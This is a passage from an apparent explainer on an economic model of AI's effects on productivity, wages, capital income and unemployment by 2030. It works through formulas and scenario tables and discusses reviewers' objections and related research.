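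The share of GDP spent on research is the same with or without AI, about 3.5 percent in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030. If AI makes GDP 8 percent larger, research spending is also 8 percent larger. The extra spending raises a growth rate of 1.67 percent a year by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the extra ideas have had little time to accumulate by 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
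| Growth of ideas in 2030 (1.67% without AI) | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |
| Stock of ideas in 2030, above the no-AI path | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.61% |

The effect on TFP is smaller still, because ideas in the model only improve labour, which accounts for 60 percent of costs. In the substantial scenario, ideas add about 0.1 percentage points, bringing the total TFP gain to 3.1 percent. In the extreme scenario, the larger research budget would raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but that would take decades.

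More than one economist who read a draft argued that this understates how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Anthropic accepts that many of the reviewers' criticisms describe real limitations. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out feedback from research to AI, so new ideas do not increase the gain per task or the share of work that AI automates. They call their estimate of the ideas channel a likely lower bound. Models that include this feedback, including one Korinek co-wrote, can produce explosive growth.

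The reviewers have a good case, because in the model AI raises research only as much as it raises GDP, even though research is mostly cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues reply that physical tasks, such as running experiments, still limit research. If AI nevertheless raised research input by half for the three years before 2030, the same equation implies that the stock of ideas would be 2.3 percent higher instead of 0.2 percent, and TFP would gain 1.4 percent from this channel. That is a large correction, but the gain would still be less than half of what AI adds by making existing tasks cheaper.

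Research on AI itself could matter more by 2030, because it changes the other inputs. If it raised the gain per task in the substantial scenario from 0.45 to the extreme scenario's 0.80, the TFP gain would rise from 0.029 to 0.048, even if reach and adoption stayed the same. Korinek and colleagues leave the user to enter any such speed-up by hand. Anthropic notes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

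## Dividing the gain between wages and capital income

In the substantial scenario, AI raises TFP by about 3 percent by 2030. Because the model has no profits, this gain goes to workers as higher wages or to the owners of capital as a higher rental price. The split depends mostly on how much capital the economy can add in a few years, which Korinek and colleagues had to assume.

### The wage and the rental price share the gain

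When markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, payments to workers and owners of capital use up the whole value of output:

$$Y = wL + rK$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $L$ the number of workers, $r$ the rental price of capital and $K$ the capital stock. For small changes, the percentage rise in output is the sum of the percentage rises on the right, each weighted by its share of income:

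$$\Delta\ln Y \approx s_L(\Delta\ln w+\Delta\ln L)+s_K(\Delta\ln r+\Delta\ln K)$$

Subtracting the contributions of extra labour and extra capital, $s_L\,\Delta\ln L$ and $s_K\,\Delta\ln K$, from both sides leaves TFP growth on the left:

$$\Delta\ln \text{TFP} \approx s_L\,\Delta\ln w + s_K\,\Delta\ln r$$

The income-weighted changes in the wage and the rental price therefore add up to the TFP gain. In the substantial scenario, Hulten's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.032, and labour's share of income starts at 0.6. If the rental price does not change, the wage rises by 0.032/0.6, or 5.4 percent. If the rental price rises by 8.1 percent, the whole gain goes to capital and the wage does not change. If the rental price rises by more than that, the wage falls.

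Dividing by labour's share and using the formula for the TFP gain ($s_L \times m \times d \times a$) gives the wage directly:

$$\Delta\ln w \approx m\,d\,a-\frac{s_K}{s_L}\,\Delta\ln r$$

Each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital lowers the average wage by two thirds of a percent. The automation share, the reinstatement ratio and $\sigma$ do not appear in this equation. They affect the average wage only by changing firms' demand for capital, and so its rental price.

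The factor-price frontier is the set of wages and rental prices of capital that a technology can support. More capital per worker moves the economy along the frontier, towards higher wages and lower rental prices. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which Korinek co-wrote, the wage approaches a ceiling as capital per worker grows without limit. Automation raises that ceiling, but workers benefit only if the economy has enough capital for the wage to get near it.

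### When the average wage cannot fall

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that if the return on capital is fixed, new technology cannot lower the average wage under fairly general conditions. Their simplest case has one good and one type of worker. Workers receive what is left of output after the owners of capital have taken their payment:

$$wL = F(L,K,\theta) - rK$$

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 a year and uses $4,000 of capital that rents for 10 percent, so owners get $400 and workers get $600. A new technology raises output by $32 with the same workers and machines. Firms then find it worthwhile to rent another $500 of capital, which adds about $50 of output and costs $50 in rent. Output is now about $1,082. Owners get $450 and workers get about $632, which is 5.3 percent more than before.

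The new capital earns only what it adds, and the old capital earns the same 10 percent as before, so the $32 goes to labour, the only input in fixed supply. This holds whether the technology replaces workers or helps them. The labour share still falls, from 60 to 58 percent, because owners supply more capital.

Caselli and Manning extend the argument to many goods and many types of worker. The average wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show that they have become cheaper. Even without that condition, at least one type of worker must gain. If workers can move freely between occupations in the long run, all workers gain.

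They also construct a case in which the average wage falls. A new technology makes capital much more valuable in producing consumer goods but does not improve the production of machines. Machines become more expensive, and their owners can gain at workers' expense. This case cannot arise in the running example because consumption and investment use the same good.

The result can fail in other ways too. If production needs another input in fixed supply, such as a rare earth used in robots, the owners of that input may take the gain. If new technology lets firms charge a larger mark-up over cost, wages can fall, although a constant mark-up would do no harm. And if the return on capital rises, the gain to workers shrinks:

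$$L\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}-K\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}$$

Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology would raise the return on capital and treated a rise as hypothetical. Manning later described the mechanism in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*. If the supply of capital is not perfectly elastic, capital is partly a fixed input and takes part of the gain. Technology then hurts workers because investment is too low.

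The result also compares economies that have fully adjusted to their technology, so it does not cover the years of adjustment. Korinek and colleagues accept it for the long run, but their projections cover only the three and a half years from mid-2026, when the return on capital can rise.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, a model of the European Union, automation raises wages when firms can rent any amount of capital at a world price, but the same automation lowers them when the capital stock is fixed.

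### How much capital the economy can add

Korinek and colleagues allow for cases between these two with a supply schedule:

$$\Delta\ln K=\varepsilon\,\Delta\ln r$$

If the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is zero, the capital stock does not respond to the rental price. If $\varepsilon$ is infinite, owners supply any amount at an unchanged price, as Caselli and Manning assume.

The schedule comes from Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in whose model households hold more wealth in the long run when it earns a higher return. Their estimate corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 6. They call it conservative because much of the evidence suggests that capital supply is less elastic, and the model economy takes decades to adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues halve it to 3, which they admit implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They lean towards a high value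 because AI mostly needs computing power, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

To find the rental price, a modeller compares this supply with the capital that firms want. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta\ln r\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon+\sigma/s_L}\left[m\,d\,a+\Big((1-\rho)-(1-\sigma)a\Big)\frac{\psi\,m\,d}{s_K}\right]$$

The bracket is the extra capital that firms would want at an unchanged rental price. In the substantial scenario it is 0.172. Of this, 0.054 keeps capital in step with the output that the productivity gain itself produces. The other 0.118 is for the tasks that AI takes over from workers. Dividing by 3 + 0.83 gives

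$$\Delta\ln r\approx\frac{0.054+0.118}{3.83}=0.045$$

The rental price rises by about 4.5 percent, which reduces the wage gain by two thirds of that, or 3 percentage points. The average wage therefore rises by about 2.4 percent instead of 5.4.

A gross rental price of 11.5 percent a year covers 5 percent for wear and a net return of 6.5 percent. A 4.5 percent rise in the gross price therefore increases the net return from 6.5 to 7.0 percent. Workers lose more than half of their possible gain to this small increase because owners receive it on the whole capital stock, which is worth about 3.5 years of GDP.

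The labour share changes through three channels:

$$\Delta\ln s_L\approx-\underbrace{(1-\rho)\psi md}_{0.068}+\underbrace{(1-\sigma)\psi mda}_{0.020}-\underbrace{(1-\sigma)\frac{s_K}{s_L}\Delta\ln r}_{0.015}\approx-0.062$$

The first term is the loss of tasks, net of new ones. The second partly offsets that loss, because tasks are complements and spending shifts towards the ones people keep. The third lowers the labour share, because a higher rental price makes the machines' tasks more expensive and shifts spending towards them. Together, the three terms take the labour share from 60 to about 56 percent.

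The wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) examines which labour share would maximise the wage. With constant returns to scale, that share depends only on capital per worker. Raising the labour share gives workers a larger part of output but also changes how much the economy produces, so a very high share is not necessarily best for them.

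### Why GDP rises much more than TFP

Output per worker is the wage divided by the labour share, so it rises by 0.024 + 0.062 = 0.086, nearly three times the TFP gain. The difference arises because TFP measures only the output that AI adds with the same amount of labour and capital, while GDP also includes what the additional machines produce.

In the full simulation of the substantial scenario, which allows for unemployment, the capital stock is 13.8 percent above the no-AI path. Capital's share of income averages 42 percent over the period, so the extra capital adds 0.054 to log GDP. The TFP gain adds 0.031, and higher unemployment subtracts about 0.005. The total is 0.080, which puts GDP 8.3 percent above the no-AI path.

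The EU model gives a larger gap. In its benchmark, capital takes over an extra 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each automated task initially costs 20 percent less. The direct saving is at most about 1 percent of costs, yet output grows by 12 percent because firms add a great deal of capital without driving up its price.

GDP is a poor guide to how much better off people are, because someone has to save to pay for the capital. If foreigners provide it, part of the extra GDP goes abroad. In the European model, governments then lose tax revenue as well, because income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and, in countries that tax owners where they live, the capital tax.

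The investment required also casts doubt on the supply schedule. The capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so adding 13.8 percent takes extra investment worth nearly half a year's GDP. Almost all of it would have to come after mid-2026, at 12 to 14 percent of GDP a year. Without AI, investment in the model is about 24 percent of GDP, enough to replace worn-out capital and expand the stock by 2 percent a year, so it would have to rise by about half. In the extreme scenario, the extra capital is worth nearly two years' GDP, and annual investment would have to be higher by about half of GDP.

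Foreign savers could supply some of this, but sums that large suggest 3 is too high for so short a period. The model also leaves out another reason for the return to rise. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so they need a higher return to save. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including this link could raise the return substantially, which would reduce the wage gain further.

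An ageing population would push the other way. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models households that save for retirement and firms that use AI as a separate kind of capital. Better AI raises the demand for capital and its return, while longer lives raise saving and lower the return. In the model, AI raises wages unless it replaces workers far more easily than standard estimates suggest. This offers limited reassurance because better AI in the model makes AI capital more productive without moving more tasks from workers to machines. In this respect, the model resembles older ones in which better machines could hardly lower pay.

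### Results for the three scenarios

The table gives the full simulation's results for the start of 2030. All figures except the net return and the labour share are percentages above the no-AI path.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Capital stock | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| GDP | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Average wage | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
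| Total pay | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Capital income | 0 | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |
| Net return on capital (% a year) | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Labour share (% of income) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

In the modest scenario, the extra GDP equals about ten months of ordinary growth, and the labour share hardly changes. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

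The average wage covers only people who have a job, so it overstates how well workers do in the extreme scenario. It rises by 9.7 percent, but total pay rises by only 0.5 percent because unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. Almost all of the increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital. The average also hides a gap between the two groups of occupations, since cognitive wages fall below the no-AI path in both the substantial and the extreme scenario.

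The survey answers give nearly the same GDP as the substantial scenario but a higher labour share, 57.2 percent, because respondents expect less automation. The average wage rises by 2.6 percent in the middle case, and the middle half of responses imply anything from no change to a 13 percent rise.

Korinek and colleagues also ran the substantial and extreme scenarios with other values of the capital supply elasticity.

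| | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=6$ | $\varepsilon=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Substantial* | | | | |
| GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Labour share | 55.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| *Extreme* | | | | |
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

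The elasticity of capital supply matters much more for the wage than for the labour share or GDP. In the extreme scenario, changing only the elasticity moves the average wage from 9.2 percent below the no-AI path to 30.1 percent above it. At the low end, real wages also fall in absolute terms. A forecaster who is certain about AI's abilities but unsure about capital supply therefore cannot say whether the average wage will rise or fall.

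### When the average wage falls

Combining the equations for the rental price and the wage gives the lowest elasticity at which the average wage still rises:

$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{1}{s_L}\left[s_K-\sigma+\psi\left(\frac{1-\rho}{a}-(1-\sigma)\right)\right]$$

If capital supply is less elastic than $\varepsilon^*$, the wage falls below the no-AI path. The term $(1-\rho)/a$ is the ratio of the tasks that workers lose to the saving from automating them. A high automation share, few new tasks and a small gain per task all raise the threshold, so the economy needs more capital to protect wages. Reach and adoption do not enter the threshold, so to a first approximation they determine how far the wage moves but not in which direction.

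For the substantial scenario,

$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{1}{0.6}\left[0.4-0.5+0.75\left(\frac{0.75}{0.45}-0.5\right)\right]=1.3$$

The assumed elasticity of 3 is well above this threshold, and workers keep about 45 percent of the wage gain they would get if the rental price did not change. If the gain per task were 0.10 instead of 0.45, the threshold would be 8.6 and the average wage would fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe this case as "so-so" automation.

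Korinek and colleagues illustrate that outcome with a mixed case. They keep the reach, adoption and gain per task of the substantial scenario, but use the extreme scenario's automation share of 90 percent, its lack of new tasks and its slow return of displaced workers to jobs, and set the elasticity to 1. GDP is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, while total labour income falls from 60 to 55.7 percent of no-AI GDP, a loss of about 7 percent for workers. The owners of capital receive the entire GDP gain plus the 4.3 points that workers lose. Fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

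The label "so-so" fits this case loosely, because AI still produces 57 percent more output per unit of cost. Wages fall because firms automate almost everything they use AI for, no new work appears and capital is scarce, so a modeller who looks only for mediocre technology could miss the fall.

Even at an elasticity of 3, the exact equations give no rise in the average wage if the gain per task is about 0.29, with the substantial scenario's other inputs and no frictions. The modest scenario assumes a gain only slightly higher, at 0.30, and the 27 percent cost saving that Acemoglu took from early trials equals a gain of 0.31. If AI spreads as widely as in the substantial scenario but saves only as much as in those trials, almost none of the benefit reaches the average worker.

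### Where the first-order formulas fail

The formulas above assume that changes are small. In the modest scenario, they give the same 0.7 percent rise in the average wage as the simulation. In the substantial scenario, they give 2.4 percent, whereas Korinek and colleagues get 1.9 percent when they solve their equations exactly and 2.1 percent when they also allow for unemployment, which removes some workers from the average.

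For the extreme scenario with an elasticity of 1, the approximation even gets the direction wrong. The inputs are $md=0.30$, $a=0.80$, $\psi=0.90$ and $\rho=0$:

$$\Delta\ln r\approx\frac{0.24+0.405}{1+0.83}=0.352,\qquad \Delta\ln w\approx0.24-\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.352=0.005$$

The average wage appears to rise by about 0.5 percent. The exact solution without frictions starts from the labour share:

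$$s_L=1-\left[0.4+0.6\,\psi md\left(e^{-(1-\sigma)a}-\rho\right)\right]e^{(1-\sigma)\Delta\ln r}$$

Since $e^{-0.4}$ is 0.670, the square bracket is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27 × 0.670 = 0.509. The wage then follows from

$$\Delta\ln w=\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\left[\ln\frac{s_L}{0.6}-\ln\Big(1-md\left[1-\rho\psi-(1-\psi)e^{-(1-\sigma)a}\right]\Big)\right]$$

The expression inside the last logarithm is 0.720. The rental price is the one at which the capital that firms want equals the capital that owners supply. Firms' demand comes from capital's share of income:

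$$\Delta\ln K=\ln\frac{1-s_L}{0.4}+\Delta\ln\frac{Y}{L}-\Delta\ln r$$

Output per worker is again the wage divided by the labour share. A computer can find the answer by trying values of $\Delta\ln r$ until both sides of the capital market agree, which happens at 0.329. At that value, the labour share is 0.401, and

$$\Delta\ln w=2\,(-0.404+0.328)=-0.151$$

The average wage is 14 percent below the no-AI path. Output per worker rises by 0.253, so capital demand is 0.404 + 0.253 − 0.329 = 0.328, which matches the supply of 0.329 apart from rounding.

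The two methods give similar increases in the rental price, 42 percent in the approximation and 39 percent in the exact solution, but different effects on wages. The approximation uses the income shares from before AI, so each 1 percent rise in the rental price lowers the wage by two thirds of a percent. But once AI has taken over 27 percent of labour's tasks, capital earns 51 percent of income even at the old rental price, and each 1 percent rise lowers the wage by slightly more than 1 percent. By the time the rental price has risen by 39 percent, capital earns 60 percent of income and a further 1 percent rise lowers the wage by 1.5 percent.

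The next table compares the change in the average wage in the extreme scenario under each method. The exact solution leaves out the faster discovery of ideas, which adds less than one percentage point.

| | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=6$ | $\varepsilon=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | +0.5% | +14% | +19% | +27% |
| Exact solution, no frictions | −14% | +6% | +16% | +29% |
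| Full simulation | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

The simulated wage is higher than the frictionless one mainly because it averages only over people in work. Each worker also has more capital because fewer people are employed, and cognitive wages take time to fall. The unemployed bear part of the loss that takes the form of lower wages in the frictionless solution.

The approximation also understates how much capital is needed to keep the average wage from falling. Solving the exact equations for the elasticity at which the wage does not change gives higher thresholds.

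| | First-order $\varepsilon^*$ | Exact $\varepsilon^*$, no frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Substantial | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Extreme | 1.0 | 2.1 |

In the first-order column, the capital elasticity required to keep the average wage from falling is lower in the extreme scenario than in the substantial one, because the gain per task is larger. In the exact column it is higher, because reach and adoption matter once automation is large enough to change the income shares. The assumed elasticity of 3 exceeds all of these thresholds, but values between 1 and 2 are plausible over three and a half years, and in that range the average wage could fall in both scenarios.

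## Moving workers from the exposed group to the other

Pay in the two groups diverges because AI shifts jobs from the exposed group to the other faster than workers can move. A modeller therefore has to work out how many workers must move and how long that takes.

### How many workers have to move

Korinek and colleagues get the number from the all-other group, where the price of each task follows the wage because AI does not affect the work. Firms buy more of every task as total output grows, and less of a task as its relative price rises. If $\ell_N$ is employment in that group, its change is

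$$\Delta\ln \ell_N=\Delta\ln\frac{Y}{L}-\sigma\,\Delta\ln w$$

Here $w$ is the common wage both groups would earn once everyone who has to move has moved. In Anthropic's construction example, if AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects go ahead and firms need more builders, though a rise in builders' pay limits the increase.

By 2030 in the substantial scenario, the log of output per worker is 0.085 higher than without AI and the log of the common wage is 0.017 higher, leaving out the small effect of faster discovery. Log employment in the all-other group therefore rises by 0.085 − 0.5 × 0.017, or about 0.076, an increase of 7.9 percent. The group has 37.6 percent of workers, so the increase equals 3 percent of the workforce. Because the workforce is fixed, the cognitive group loses the same number of people, or 4.8 percent of its workers.

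Output and the wage both depend on the AI inputs, so a modeller can also calculate the shift directly from those inputs:

$$\Delta\ln \ell_N\approx(1-\rho)\,\psi\,md+(1-\sigma)(1-\psi)\,md\,a$$

The first term is the work that automation takes from people, net of new tasks. It is 0.068 in the substantial scenario. The second, 0.007, is the labour that firms no longer need because assisted workers finish faster. Half of the time they save goes into doing more of the same task, because $\sigma$ is 0.5.

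The rental price of capital does not appear in this formula. Scarce capital lowers output per worker by half as much as it lowers the wage, and when $\sigma$ is 0.5, the effects of these two changes on the all-other group's employment cancel out. The supply of capital can therefore determine whether the average wage rises or falls without changing how many people have to move.

The exact solution gives these shifts, measured from 2024, if everyone who has to move has moved by 2030:

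| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-other jobs | +1.3% | +7.9% | +38.9% |
| Cognitive jobs | −0.8% | −4.8% | −23.4% |
| Workers who change group, as a share of all workers | 0.5% | 3.0% | 14.6% |

### Why the move takes time

As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, basic task-based models assume that everyone who wants a job has one. In reality, workers may lack the skills for the jobs on offer, take time to find work, or lose their jobs because employers do not cut pay. Korinek and colleagues include some of these obstacles in a monthly simulation.

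Employers could keep every cognitive worker if they cut pay far enough, but wages in the model are sticky, and the cognitive wage closes only half the gap to that level in a year. The evidence on how fast wages adjust is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests that only about a tenth of the gap closes in a year, while the pay of new hires follows productivity almost one for one. Korinek and colleagues choose a half because they expect wages to adjust faster when a shock is large and permanent. Pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, for example.

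While cognitive pay is too high, firms want fewer cognitive workers than they have. They first stop replacing people who quit, and lay off workers only if that is not enough. In normal times, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month. In the substantial scenario, the number of cognitive workers firms need falls by only about 0.2 percent a month even in 2029, so not replacing people who quit is enough, and the model has essentially no layoffs. The workers who lose out are those who quit a cognitive job and find fewer openings for the next one. In the extreme scenario, the group has to shrink by roughly 1 percent a month in 2029, so firms also lay people off.

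Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, also finds that employment can fall a long way without layoffs. The paper simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, layoffs account for 7.2 of the 12.2 jobs that people lose, and reduced hiring accounts for the other 5.0. When AI costs as much as a person, all the losses come from reduced hiring.

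Employers in the growing group also don't hire all the workers they need at once. Each month they advertise enough openings to replace people who leave, plus a fraction of the extra workers they need. That fraction is 10 percent in the modest scenario, 25 percent in the substantial and 50 percent in the extreme. These fractions are assumptions about how quickly employers can recruit and train. Employers expect to fill about 65 percent of their openings within a month.

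The last obstacle is the difficulty of changing group. If $U_C$ and $U_N$ are the numbers of unemployed people from each group, the search effort directed at jobs in the all-other group is

$$S_N=\mu\,U_C+U_N$$

Someone from the cognitive group counts as only a fraction $\mu$ of a searcher there, because some of their skills are specific to their old occupation. Hires then depend on search effort $S$ and openings $v$:

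$$H=\chi\,\frac{S\,v}{\left(S^{\iota}+v^{\iota}\right)^{1/\iota}}$$

With $\chi$ at 0.76 and $\iota$ at 1.27, hires cannot exceed the number of searchers or the number of openings. When openings are scarce, extra searchers add very few hires.

To estimate $\mu$, Korinek and colleagues use US household survey data for 2010 to 2019. Among unemployed people who found a job, 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations moved to the all-other group, and 11 percent of those from the all-other group moved the opposite way. The odds of moving are therefore 19/81 and 11/89. Each equals $\mu$ multiplied by how fast the other group hires relative to the worker's own. Multiplying the two odds cancels the hiring rates and leaves $\mu^2$, so

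$$\mu=\sqrt{\frac{19}{81}\times\frac{11}{89}}=0.17$$

With this value, an unemployed cognitive worker in normal times has about an 18 percent chance each month of finding another cognitive job and a 4 percent chance of finding one in the other group. The substantial scenario lowers $\mu$ to 0.08 and the extreme scenario lowers it to 0.04. Unless openings increase, the monthly chance of finding a job in the other group falls to about 2 percent in the substantial scenario and to less than 1 percent in the extreme one.

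Korinek and colleagues justify the lower values partly by differences within the cognitive group. Only 10 percent of managers and professionals who find a new job leave cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. Fitting $\mu$ to managers and professionals alone gives about 0.09, while fitting it to sales and office workers would give about 0.3. The substantial scenario therefore in effect treats displaced sales and office workers like displaced managers and professionals. If AI mainly displaces clerical and sales workers, as the International Monetary Fund's sorting of occupations suggests, 0.08 is too pessimistic. The other reason for a low value is that many people will be searching at once for jobs that do not exist yet, which is plausible, but nobody has measured this effect for AI.

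Respondents to the survey of US adults were told that a job search normally takes three months, and the median respondent expected someone displaced by AI to need about eight months to find work in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues lower $\mu$ in the same proportion, to 0.064.

### Jobs and pay in each group by 2030

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
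| Cognitive wage, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| All-other wage, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Unemployment rises because the cognitive group sheds workers faster than the other group takes them on. In the extreme scenario, the cognitive group sheds about 13 percent of the labour force between mid-2026 and 2030, and the other group absorbs about 5 percent. The remaining 8 percent raise the unemployment rate from 3.8 to 11.9 percent. For comparison, the annual US rate peaked at just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. In the substantial scenario, the cognitive group sheds 2.3 percent of the labour force and the other group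 absorbs 1.7 percent.

Unemployment among workers from the all-other group falls from 5.4 percent to a little under 5 percent in the substantial scenario and about 4 percent in the extreme scenario. Employers there cannot find enough people, so they bid up wages. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, the group's employment has grown only about 13 percent since mid-2026, a third of the growth it would eventually reach.

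The wage gap between the groups lasts only while workers are moving. Once the move is complete, both groups in the extreme scenario earn about 6 percent more than on the no-AI path. But in 2030, cognitive workers earn about 6 percent less than in mid-2026, after inflation. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent below the no-AI path, because fewer people work there and they earn less. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the loss would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

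The employment figures are shares of a growing labour force, so the number of cognitive jobs still grows slightly in the modest scenario and falls by about 3 percent, rather than 3.9 percent, in the substantial one.

### If wages were more flexible or more rigid

How quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers lose mainly wages or mainly jobs. The table shows results for different values of $\xi$, the fraction of the wage gap that remains after a year. When $\xi$ is zero, pay adjusts immediately, and when it is 0.9, closing half the gap takes nearly seven years.

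| | Substantial, $\xi=0.5$ | Substantial, $\xi=0.9$ | Extreme, $\xi=0$ | Extreme, $\xi=0.5$ | Extreme, $\xi=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage | −0.3% | +1.4% | −42.2% | −11.5% | +2.8% |
| All-other wage | +5.9% | +3.7% | +70.1% | +33.6% | +21.1% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −3.9% | −5.0% | −1.3% | −21.5% | −28.5% |
| Cognitive unemployment | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
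| GDP | +8.3% | +7.7% | +36.6% | +32.4% | +29.2% |

With fully flexible wages, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario falls by 42 percent and unemployment hardly changes. Pay falls this far because demand for cognitive workers responds weakly to their wage. By 2030, AI has taken over so much cognitive work that, at unchanged output and pay, firms would need only 55 percent of the group's workers. The 37 percent rise in GDP increases that to about 75 percent. Employing nearly all the rest requires demand to rise by another 32 percent, which takes a 42 percent wage cut when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

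When pay is flexible in the model, workers in the all-other group earn nearly three times as much as those in the cognitive group by 2030, yet almost nobody switches. People can change groups only through unemployment. They decide whether to quit based on how easy it is to find a job, and they divide their search between the groups in fixed proportions whatever the pay. Real workers would respond to a gap that large, so the 42 percent fall is probably exaggerated.

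In the model, new entrants to the labour force also ignore pay and join the two groups in proportion to their size. Yet Korinek and colleagues note that much of the adjustment between occupations has historically come from people entering and leaving the labour force. In setting the quit rate, they assume that 5 percent of workers leave the labour force each year. If new entrants replace them, entrants would make up about 17 percent of the workforce after three and a half years. In the substantial scenario, the whole shift could then happen if only about one entrant in six chose an all-other job over a cognitive one, and unemployment might barely rise. In the extreme scenario, redirecting entrants would not be enough, because more people have to move than there are entrants heading for cognitive jobs.

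### Whether exposed occupations shrink at all

Some economists who read a draft doubted that AI would shrink exposed occupations and thought they might grow. Autor and Thompson (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that some exposed occupations will employ more people because the work will require less expertise, which lets more people do it. The two-group model cannot represent this because it assumes all cognitive workers are identical. In the model, exposed occupations can still grow if cheaper cognitive work increases demand so much that firms need more people to do it.

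From the formula for the shift between groups, cognitive employment grows only if

$$\sigma>1+\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{1-\rho\psi}{1-\psi}$$

If AI only assists workers, so that $\psi$ is zero, the condition is that $\sigma$ exceeds 1. Automation raises this threshold quickly, to 3.6 with the substantial scenario's other inputs and to 2.2 with the median survey answers. Both are far above the 0.5 in the model and the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Jones and Tonetti draw on.

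The next table shows how far cognitive employment would eventually change with the substantial scenario's reach, adoption and gain per task.

| | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of AI use is automation, one new task per four automated ($\psi=0.75$, $\rho=0.25$) | −4.8% | −3.8% |
| One quarter is automation, one new task per two automated ($\psi=0.25$, $\rho=0.5$) | −2.1% | +0.5% |

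Cognitive jobs increase only when all three inputs change together, and then only slightly. A $\sigma$ of 1.5 has some support from studies of occupations, but an automation share of 25 percent is well below the half to three quarters found in current records of Claude use.

New tasks could protect cognitive jobs even without an unusual value of $\sigma$. If new tasks kept pace with automation, as they roughly did from 1947 to 1987, $\rho$ would equal 1. Cognitive employment would then eventually fall by only 0.4 percent, with everything else as in the substantial scenario.

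The reviewers' objection is therefore stronger for individual occupations than for the cognitive group as a whole. If software gets cheaper, customers can switch to it from other things, and programmers may gain at the expense of other cognitive workers. But the group includes more than 60 percent of American workers, and for the whole group to grow, it would have to draw spending away from food, housing, transport and care.

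The response of demand also determines whether better AI helps or harms exposed workers. A larger gain per task means that more people have to move if $\sigma$ is below 1, and fewer if it is above 1. Fofanah finds the second pattern in a simulation where cheap AI leads firms to expand. AI that costs as much as a person raises unemployment by 9.2 percentage points, while AI at 70 percent of the human wage raises it by 4.1. The simulation is a small artificial labour market, so these numbers are not forecasts.

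Extra demand also depends on firms lowering their prices, which takes time. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, model two sectors, only one of which adopts AI. Customers always spend the same share of their money on each, so $\sigma$ between the sectors is 1. If prices adjusted at once, AI that only helps workers would leave the adopting sector's employment unchanged. But prices adjust slowly, so customers do not buy enough extra output to keep everyone employed, and unemployment rises for a while even in this favourable case. Korinek and colleagues assume that prices adjust immediately, which makes their projections slightly too optimistic about exposed workers in the short run.

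### Lost income and lost spending

The model also assumes that firms can sell everything the economy can produce. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that people who lose their jobs or income normally spend less, which causes further losses. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot generate this feedback.

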